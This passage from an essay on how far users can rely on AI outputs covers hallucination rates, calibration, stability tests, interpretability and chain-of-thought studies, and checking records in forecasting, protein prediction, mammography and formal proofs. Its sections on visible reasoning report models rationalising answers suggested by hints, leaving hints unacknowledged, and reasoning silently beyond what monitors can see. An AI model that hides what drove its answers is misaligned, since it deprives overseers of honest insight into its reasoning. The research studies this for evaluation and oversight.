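Other models guess much less. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate of 4.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon on the same test, the lowest among models that got at least 45 per cent of the questions right.

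A rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are false. Suppose that two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that one has a rate of 59 per cent and the other 4.2 per cent:

| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 600 | 236 | 164 | 72% |
| 4.2% | 600 | 17 | 383 | 97% |

The two models are equally accurate, but a user has far more reason to believe an answer from the second. Someone like Dr Clark, who believes whatever appears on the screen, benefits especially from a model that declines to answer, because the model does some of the checking that Clark doesn't.

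Kalai and colleagues blame guessing partly on tests that give no credit for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives some credit in the overall index it launched in October 2026, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the total and avoiding hallucination counts for 5 per cent. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy therefore still raises the total twice as much as the same gain in avoiding hallucination, and a model can reach second place while guessing most of the time.

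Declining to answer is an all-or-nothing way to express doubt. A model could also state how confident it is, and testers could then check its calibration, meaning whether answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) used one set of multiple-choice questions to compare the model before and after the later stages of training, which made it a better assistant. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point to about 7, so the later training seems to have made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

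Users need a model's confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a score meant to reward calibration in models built for choosing between options. A right answer earns between 50 and 100 points and a wrong one between 0 and 50, and the model's confidence sets the score within that range. The leading models, which were specialised systems rather than general chat models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 73.

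A score of this kind needs a formula that doesn't reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose a right answer earned 50 points plus half the stated confidence, and a wrong one earned 50 minus half of it. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would average 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 points if it stated 60 per cent, but 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 if it claimed certainty. To remove this advantage, the penalty for a wrong answer must grow faster with stated confidence than the reward for a right one.

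All these measurements also depend on testers having the right answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that the supplied answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible. A model that made no mistakes would have scored about 84 per cent on those 99 questions, and testers might have described its other answers as confident errors. Wrong answer keys are easier to catch on easy questions, such as counting mugs, because anyone can check the answer.

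### Answers that never change

Stability is easier to test than reliability because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Artificial Analysis includes a stability test in its Decision Index, the set of tests that uses the new calibration score. Testers repeat 120 questions with the options in a different order, the labels swapped, or "yes" and "no" reversed, and measure how far the model's probabilities shift.

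A steady answer isn't necessarily a good one. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with people on questions about values. When the researchers reworded a question, people gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 per cent of the time, and the other eight always did. Those eight may just be applying a fixed response to a question on which reasonable people hesitate, so it would be odd to conclude that their values are better founded than people's.

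A model that is unaffected by one change to a question may still be affected by another. In the same study, reversing the order of the options in a survey question about politics changed the share of people choosing a particular answer by 4.4 percentage points. For a Mistral model, the share changed by 10.6 points, although rewording had not affected that model's answers about values at all. A user who has tested a model only with paraphrases could easily miss its sensitivity to the order of options.

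### The reliance certificate

Many people consult models about decisions that have no answer key, such as which of two candidates to hire. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose using a model's stability to judge how far a user may rely on such a recommendation. They use "warrant" for the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. Their usage differs from Burge's and is closer to the idea of a safe belief, because it concerns what would happen if circumstances were slightly different.

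Their "reliance certificate" puts a choice between two options through four tiers of tests:

- **T0** repeats the same question to see whether the model changes its mind.
- **T1** changes the presentation but not the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better.
- **T2** makes the situation more specific.
- **T3** makes it broader, or moves to a related situation.

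A recommendation's grade depends only on the first tier at which it changes. It gets No Warrant if that tier is T0 or T1, Conditional Warrant if it is T2, and Basic Warrant if it is T3. A recommendation that never changes gets Strong Warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc mention the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Suppose a model's answer is "laptop". At T0, the tester asks ten more times, with the usual sampling randomness, and gets "laptop" each time. At T1, the tester reverses the order of the options, then asks which is worse, and then replaces "college" with "university". The laptop still comes out ahead. At T2, the answer is a laptop for engineering students but a tablet for illustration students. The grade is therefore Conditional Warrant, and the user can see from the reversal that they next need to find out what the student is studying.

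If the model had recommended a laptop for every kind of college student but a tablet for small children, the grade would have been Basic Warrant. The different recommendation for small children wouldn't count against the advice about college students, but it would be a reason not to extend that advice to a seven-year-old.

Vardi and Sedoc point out that people are hard to test in this way, because they remember their earlier answers. The researchers who had radiologists rate the same mammograms twice had to wait several weeks between sessions. A tester can put each version of a question to a model in a new conversation, so its earlier answers can't affect later ones. The tester must still assume that the model doesn't answer differently because it recognises the test.

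### How well the certificate works

Vardi and Sedoc had another model write the variations for 100 everyday questions. They asked 18 people to judge a sample of 24 variations, and most of the judges agreed with the intended tier for 23 of them.

The researchers also prepared 40 questions for which experts had decided the correct grade in advance. Average grades followed the experts' order for all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant for five. But the grades exactly matched the experts' on only 60 per cent of questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model tested, and 30 per cent with GPT-4.1 Nano. Random grading would match about 25 per cent.

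The experts had named a preferred option for 30 of the 40 questions. Every model recommendation on these questions that was graded above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging evidence that stability can indicate reliability, but 30 questions are too few to show how often stability would mislead users.

The original 100 questions had no expert answers, so Vardi and Sedoc compared the grades with how far the people answering each question, about 21 of them, agreed. Higher grades went with greater agreement for all seven models, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. The rank correlations for those six ran from 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that grades and agreement put the questions in the same order. Most of the information came from the early tiers. Adding T1 to T0 clearly improved the prediction of agreement for six models, but adding T3 at the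 end did not clearly improve it for any.

The certificate also detected unstable recommendations that the models' stated confidence did not reveal. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for one with 1,000. Two models gave recommendations with a stated confidence of 100 per cent, but changed them when the tester repeated or rephrased the question. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence was only 45 per cent on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet it gave the same recommendation in every test. A user who looked only at stated confidence would have put more trust in the less stable recommendations.

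Agreement among people is a poor substitute for truth, however. One of the questions was whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. The answer is coal, but people split 14 to 8, so at least eight of the 22 were wrong. Five of the seven models earned Basic Warrant on this question. Those grades look too high when judged by how far people agreed, even though the question has a clear answer. Agreement can also make a wrong model's grade look deserved, when nearly everyone shares a misconception and the model has learned it from their writing.

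Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest trying a model on a wide range of decisions first and rejecting it if its grades hardly vary. This would catch a model that is stubborn about everything, but not one that is stubborn about only a single subject, such as the right dose of a particular drug.

A related problem with T2 seems to me more serious. A model will pass this tier if it overlooks a relevant exception and fail if it notices the exception. For example, a model that ignored the broken leg of Meehl's cinema-goer would give the same answer in the more specific situation, and could get a higher grade than a model that took the leg into account. The certificate therefore works best with models that are already good at recognising exceptions, and users need other evidence that a model has this skill.

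A failure at T0 or T1 is more informative than a pass. If a model recommends whichever of two candidates is named first, an employer learns that the recommendation has no stable basis, even without knowing which candidate is better. If the recommendation passes every test, the employer still needs a reason to think the model judges candidates well, such as how the people it recommended in the past performed.

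## Studies of what happens inside models

An employer who asks a model twenty versions of the same question can see how its recommendations vary, but not how the model produces them. Until recently, hardly anyone could check whether an inference took place inside a model. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, can now do so in some cases. They look for intermediate results inside the model, change them, and see whether the output changes.

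### How researchers find features and test them

Finding out what activates each unit, or neuron, in a network is the simplest way to study it, but this usually fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to replace a model's neurons. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret because few of them are active at any moment. Researchers label each feature by collecting passages of text that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature. For a given prompt, they then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the output, and draw the connections as a graph.

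The graph describes the substitute, which approximates the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. The researchers test it by intervening on the original model. They suppress a group of features, or activate an inactive one, and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. They choose their labels before measuring any effects, so they can't adjust the labels to fit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

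Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, they asked it to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin" without writing anything else first. It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such words.

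The graph suggested that it did some of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". But Dallas also had a direct connection to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The interventions gave these results:

| Change made inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
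| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered with California's capital. This is the best evidence of a real intermediate step, because the swap would not have had that effect if the Texas features had merely accompanied the original answer.

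Some intermediate states work more like goals than premises. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word of a line, such as "rabbit", were sometimes active before it had written the line's first word. When the researchers activated features for a different last word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

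When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. Schools don't teach addition this way, but the method is sensible, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to add and to describe addition separately. Its descriptions imitate explanations in its training text, whereas gradient descent produced its method of adding without anyone describing it. Shoppers in the stockings experiments similarly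 gave plausible but false reasons for choosing a pair.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of scientific references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model had learned a step it could use on many problems, which it could not have done by memorising the answer to "36 + 59".

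These studies can't show how common such intermediate steps are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Their method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The model may have taken intermediate steps even if a graph shows none.

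### Whether visible reasoning produced the answer

A model's visible reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, is not always a record of how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The researchers found that the model had internally divided 4 by 5 to get a figure that would lead to the suggested answer. When they changed the suggestion, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model correctly worked out 8 whatever answer they suggested.

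Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models acknowledge hints of this kind. The experiment used 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did so in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases, but the rate depended heavily on the hint:

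| What the hint stated | Share of influenced answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gave this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

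The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with their size.

These figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent, up from 53.9. A model that mentions the professor and then gives a different argument for the same answer would pass the word search, but might not satisfy a judge who asks whether the reasoning relied on the professor. The stricter standard is better for finding out what drove the answer.

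Omitting a hint doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning did no work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that visible reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model got its answer, when the model needs it to do the task. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They looked at many points in each model's reasoning and tried to predict its final answer from there in three ways:

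1. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the answer from activity inside the model.
2. They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
3. They asked another model whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

On questions that mostly tested recall, the first two methods often revealed the final answer long before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, very closely for DeepSeek-R1 and less closely for GPT-OSS-120B. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80 per cent of the text on the easier recall questions but only 30 per cent on the harder science questions, with similar accuracy.

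So a model's visible reasoning is least likely to affect its answer on easy questions, where people can often check the answer without it. On hard questions, the answer does seem to depend on the reasoning, but a user may not have the expertise to follow it.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a tool. They could sometimes predict the decision from a model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Because prediction alone doesn't show that the activity causes the decision, they also altered the activity associated with it. The behaviour flipped in between 7 and 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

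### Reasoning that models don't write down

Models can now solve fairly difficult problems without any visible reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions while preventing them from writing anything before their answers. They measured each question's difficulty by how long it takes a person. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some questions test recall, so the three minutes aren't all reasoning. But the models may also underperform because they aren't used to answering immediately.

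In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published newer results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Overall, it found that several of the properties that let people follow what models are doing are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without written working. The best earlier model the institute tested could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These figures cover only mathematics, so they don't continue the trend that Ward and colleagues measured, but they suggest a large jump.

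OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces models' improvement at solving problems without writing down their reasoning partly to the first stage of training. Models that predict text better are also better at this, and some changes to a network's layout help too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the forum writer draganover, gathers more evidence of the link with prediction and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" network. A looped network passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once, so it can take more steps before it produces a word.

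An answer without any working shown is therefore poor evidence that the model took no steps to reach it. The model may have taken as many steps as a person would in half an hour, none of which the user can check.

### What models can report about themselves

People often ask a model why it gave an answer, and many see only its final response. In cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, Young searched the reasoning text and the final response for words that referred to the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A word search is a crude measure, and nobody had asked these models to list their influences. Still, someone who read only the final responses would usually have had no sign of the hint's effect.

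Whether a model acknowledges an influence on its answer also depends on the kind of influence. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A single failure rate is therefore not enough to describe how well a model reports on itself.

A model may be better at reporting whether it can answer a question than how it reached an answer. Young also cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism that may contribute to this ability. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. The researchers could change these features to make the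 model behave as though it had information it lacked.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. In one case, the model seems to have invented a paper because it recognised the author's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of their papers. A model that recognises a name probably has some information about the person, but it may lack details such as the titles of their papers.

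The difference matters to Dr Baker, who relies on a record of checked results. A hospital can check a model's statements that it is probably right against biopsies, and if they agree often enough, the statements become useful evidence. A statement such as "I relied on the ragged edge of the mass" is much harder to test, because a biopsy shows whether there is a tumour but not what the model relied on.

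### Steps in the model and reasons for the user

Whether the step through Texas counts as inference depends on what inference requires. If an intermediate state only has to carry information and affect the answer because of that information, the swap with California is good evidence that the model made an inference. Some philosophers also require the thinker to have beliefs, or to take the premises as supporting the conclusion, and no circuit study has settled whether models do either.

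Even if the model did make an inference, that gives Dr Clark no reason to believe the answer. He reads "Austin" on a screen and believes it, without access to the model's intermediate step through Texas. Similarly, Pettit distinguished the steps by which the mind parses a sentence from a hearer's reasons for believing that it has a particular meaning. Reliabilists, unlike internalists, can still say that the hidden steps help to justify Clark's belief if they make the model more reliable.

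The researchers who found the Texas step have a reason to expect that the model will also answer correctly about Houston. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have given them that reason. Baker could acquire a similar reason from a published study of a scan classifier. Lindsey and colleagues found interpretable steps in a simple medical case with textbook symptoms, but they warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous process, so failing to find a bad step would reassure Baker only a little.

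A user who checks a written argument, as with the factors of 391, has a reason to believe the answer even if the argument didn't produce it. The same is true of a computer-checked proof. Checking can also expose a bad argument. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so anyone with a scientific calculator can see that the model's 0.8 is wrong, without knowing that it worked backwards from the hint.

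A user who can't check the argument gains very little from it. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and writes a persuasive argument for 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. Then

odds that the answer is right = (0.80 ÷ 0.20) × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 4.2 to 1

which is a probability of about 81 per cent. Reading the argument has raised it by one point. Now suppose a more expert user can spot the flaw in half of the persuasive arguments for wrong answers and never rejects a good one. If an argument survives this user's check, the second fraction becomes 0.95 ÷ 0.45, and the probability rises to about 89 per cent.

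Most of the benefit comes from the user's ability to find mistakes. A fluent argument may do harm if it makes a non-expert user much more confident than one extra point warrants.

### Explanations produced after the answer

The same issue arises with models that don't write anything about their decisions. Researchers often explain these models afterwards with separate tools, such as LIME. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends such explanations in science, and distinguishes three things that critics tend to run together:

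- *f*, the real pattern in the world, such as how features of tissue relate to cancer
- *h*, the approximation of that pattern that a model has learned
- *p*, a simpler approximation of the model, which people can understand

Cynthia Rudin objects that the explanation *p* only approximates the model *h*, so it doesn't show people how the model works. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods of scoring how much each feature contributed to an output can do no better than random guessing for inferring a neural network's behaviour. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warn of "false hope" in critical uses, because an explanation can seem to provide understanding without a reliable basis. Other researchers have proved that, for most models of any complexity, no practical computation is guaranteed to find an explanation that is both easy to understand and faithful to the model.

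Oh accepts that these explanations are imperfect, but argues that scientists mainly want to learn about *f*. Scientists have always used simplified models that are false in some respects, and they can learn from them if they know the models' limits and test the results. Oh draws on Emily Sullivan's view that the evidence connecting a model to the world matters more than how much anyone knows about its insides.

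Both sides can be right, because the critics are mostly concerned with the step from *p* to *h* and Oh with the step from *p* to *f*. Suppose an explanation tool suggests that a network detects breast cancer from the texture of tissue far from any lump. The tool may be wrong about the network, but researchers could still follow a few thousand women and find that those with this texture develop cancer more often. The study would then justify believing that the texture is linked to cancer, even if the tool's explanation of the network was poor.

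But in that case the explanation only supplied the idea, which the study then justified. Oh nearly grants this by requiring rigorous testing, and limits the defence to models that help scientists make discoveries, leaving out generative ones. A scientist can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and spend years testing it, but Baker has to decide about one patient this week. A biopsy that could confirm the explanation's claim about the tissue would also show whether there was a tumour, so Baker would no longer need the explanation.

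## Records of models in use

A biopsy shows whether a network diagnosed one patient correctly, and a few thousand biopsies show how accurate the network is on the patients a hospital actually treats. Few fields have a check this good. In some fields, people find out within days whether a model's output was correct, but in others they may never find out.

| Field | What shows whether an output was right | Usual wait |
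|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Measurements of the weather | Hours to two weeks |
| Protein structure | Laboratory measurements of the same protein | Months or years, if anyone makes them |
| Breast screening | Biopsies, and cancers that appear later | Up to two years |
| Formal mathematics | A proof-checking program | Usually short |
| Open-ended research | Expert judgement | Varies, and experts may disagree |

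### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model every day since February 2025, alongside an older model that computes the weather from the laws of physics. It compares both with readings from weather balloons, ground stations and other instruments. A ten-day forecast can be checked after ten days, against weather the forecasters can't influence. The readings aren't independent, since one badly forecast storm worsens the scores at hundreds of stations, but a year has many storms on which to test the models.

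Forecasters usually run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is. A common way to score such a set of forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score:

score = average distance between the forecasts and what happened − ½ × average distance between two forecasts picked at random

A lower score is better. Suppose a storm's wind reaches 50 metres per second. If half the forecasts were 40 and half were 60, the score is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5. If they were all 60, it is 10. So when forecasts are equally far off, the score is worse if they all agree than if their spread indicates uncertainty.

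*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used this score to compare learned models with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in a study of 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models' advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which learned models predicted storm paths at least as well as the physics-based model but consistently underestimated wind speeds.

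Even daily checks of a model's forecasts are only as reliable as the data used for them. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Its grid is too coarse to capture the centre of a cyclone, so its strongest storms are weaker than the real ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that the operational models' storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's, even though their later training had used other data. Scoring these models only against ERA5 would miss the error they share with it. The study also compared the forecasts with specialists' estimates of each storm's position and strength, which can reveal that error.

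A good record on daily forecasts can hide a model's weaknesses, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues showed in the 2025 study *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it. The researchers created this situation by removing strong cyclones from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, another without any cyclones in categories 3 to 5 (the strongest on the five-point scale), and others without these cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

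All the versions forecast the world's weather about equally accurately. But the version trained on no strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weak storms how strong ones develop. The versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean showed some skill in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from storms in the other. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in Dubai's record rain of April 2024. The model GraphCast predicted the storm eight days ahead. Its training data contained nothing so extreme in that region, but it had learned from comparable storms elsewhere.

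Ordinary scores don't reveal this kind of distribution shift. An agency using the version trained without strong cyclones could have seen excellent results for years, until the first great hurricane. The 2026 study doesn't remove the worry, because real models do train on strong cyclones, and the danger is a storm stronger than any of those. For such events, *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a learned model only to choose which runs of a physics-based model to continue, so the estimate of how often the extreme occurs comes from the physics-based model.

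### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the sequence of amino acids.

Much of the confidence in AlphaFold comes from CASP, a blind test that researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. Nobody could have trained on the answers or picked the version that did best on them, so CASP avoids the main weaknesses of public benchmarks.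 But it favours proteins whose shape a laboratory can determine, which tend to be less flexible.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part of the prediction would match an experiment. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and a score below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. A biologist can therefore rely on the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the low-scoring ones.

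Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaFold's protein structure predictions that had high confidence scores in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). They compared the predictions directly with the electron density maps that crystallographers get from x-rays, so that earlier interpretations of the maps could not influence the result. Many predictions matched remarkably well, but roughly a tenth of the parts with very high confidence were wrong by more than two ångströms, which is longer than a typical chemical bond. One reason is that the predictions did not account for other molecules attached to the protein, which can change its shape.

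How much these errors matter depends on the use. Someone deciding which part of a protein to alter in the next experiment can accept them, while someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein often can't. Duede (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, arguing that a network's opacity does no harm when scientists use its output to decide what to investigate, but becomes a problem when they present the output as a finding. He uses protein folding as his example of the problem because he doesn't accept a good test record as enough. That seems too strict for AlphaFold. Its record in blind tests, together with a tested confidence score, is good evidence that a protein has roughly the predicted shape, though not that every atom is in the predicted position.

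### Breast screening

When a network classifies a mammogram as normal, nobody orders a biopsy, so a missed cancer can stay hidden for a long time. Sweden's MASAI trial therefore waited and counted "interval cancers", those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Many of these are cancers that screening missed.

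The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

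| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44 per cent less reading to do, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

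The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers is the least certain of these results. There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without, so the true effect could plausibly range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and its results met that standard.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm, and it will take longer to learn how many.

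A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, and radiologists decided which women to call back. A low score from the system meant only that one radiologist read the scan instead of two. AJMC quotes Gommers' conclusion that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. The results don't show what would happen if a hospital sent women home based on the system's score alone. Dr Baker could cite the trial to justify replacing a second reader with a network, but not to justify giving up reading scans.

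### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a model's record can become irrelevant when its proofs can be checked mechanically. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which every definition and step is explicit. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

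Someone who believes a theorem because a proof assistant's kernel accepted the model's proof is relying on the kernel's check, not on the model's skill. The proof would be just as good even if the model failed at 999 problems out of 1,000 and found it on the ten-thousandth attempt. By contrast, the best test score out of 100 attempts is partly due to luck.

The number of attempts matters if the proof checker has a flaw. Suppose the flaw lets through one false proof in a million. A single false proof would almost certainly fail, but a system that submitted a million of them would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Running a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk.

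A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses what people meant by it. Some of Lean's conventions can surprise newcomers. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, so the claim that n − 1 is always less than n fails when n is 0. The danger is greater with long definitions. If a definition of a quantum theory required too little, a trivial theory in which particles never interact might satisfy it. The kernel would then accept a proof from which physicists would learn almost nothing.

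So people have to read the definitions. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November, while a 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Deciding whether the definitions and the final statement are right takes expertise, but much less work than checking 1,147 pages. It would be better if someone other than OpenAI appointed the people who do this.

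A model can also help with mathematics without producing a proof. Duede describes researchers who trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the signature and the measurements were probably connected. The researchers then found which three measurements affected the predictions most and used them to formulate a conjecture. Their first version had counterexamples, but they proved a corrected one. Because the theorem has a proof, its certainty does not depend on the network's accuracy.

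In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to draw out the new ideas or credit earlier work. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. He points out that some human proofs were already too long for any one mathematician to absorb.

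Both sides can agree that the theorems are true. A mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted a proof has excellent reason to believe the theorem, but may not know why it holds or whether the same method would work on a related problem. The medallists are right that this lack of understanding is a real loss, and more checking cannot repair it.

### Work without an answer key

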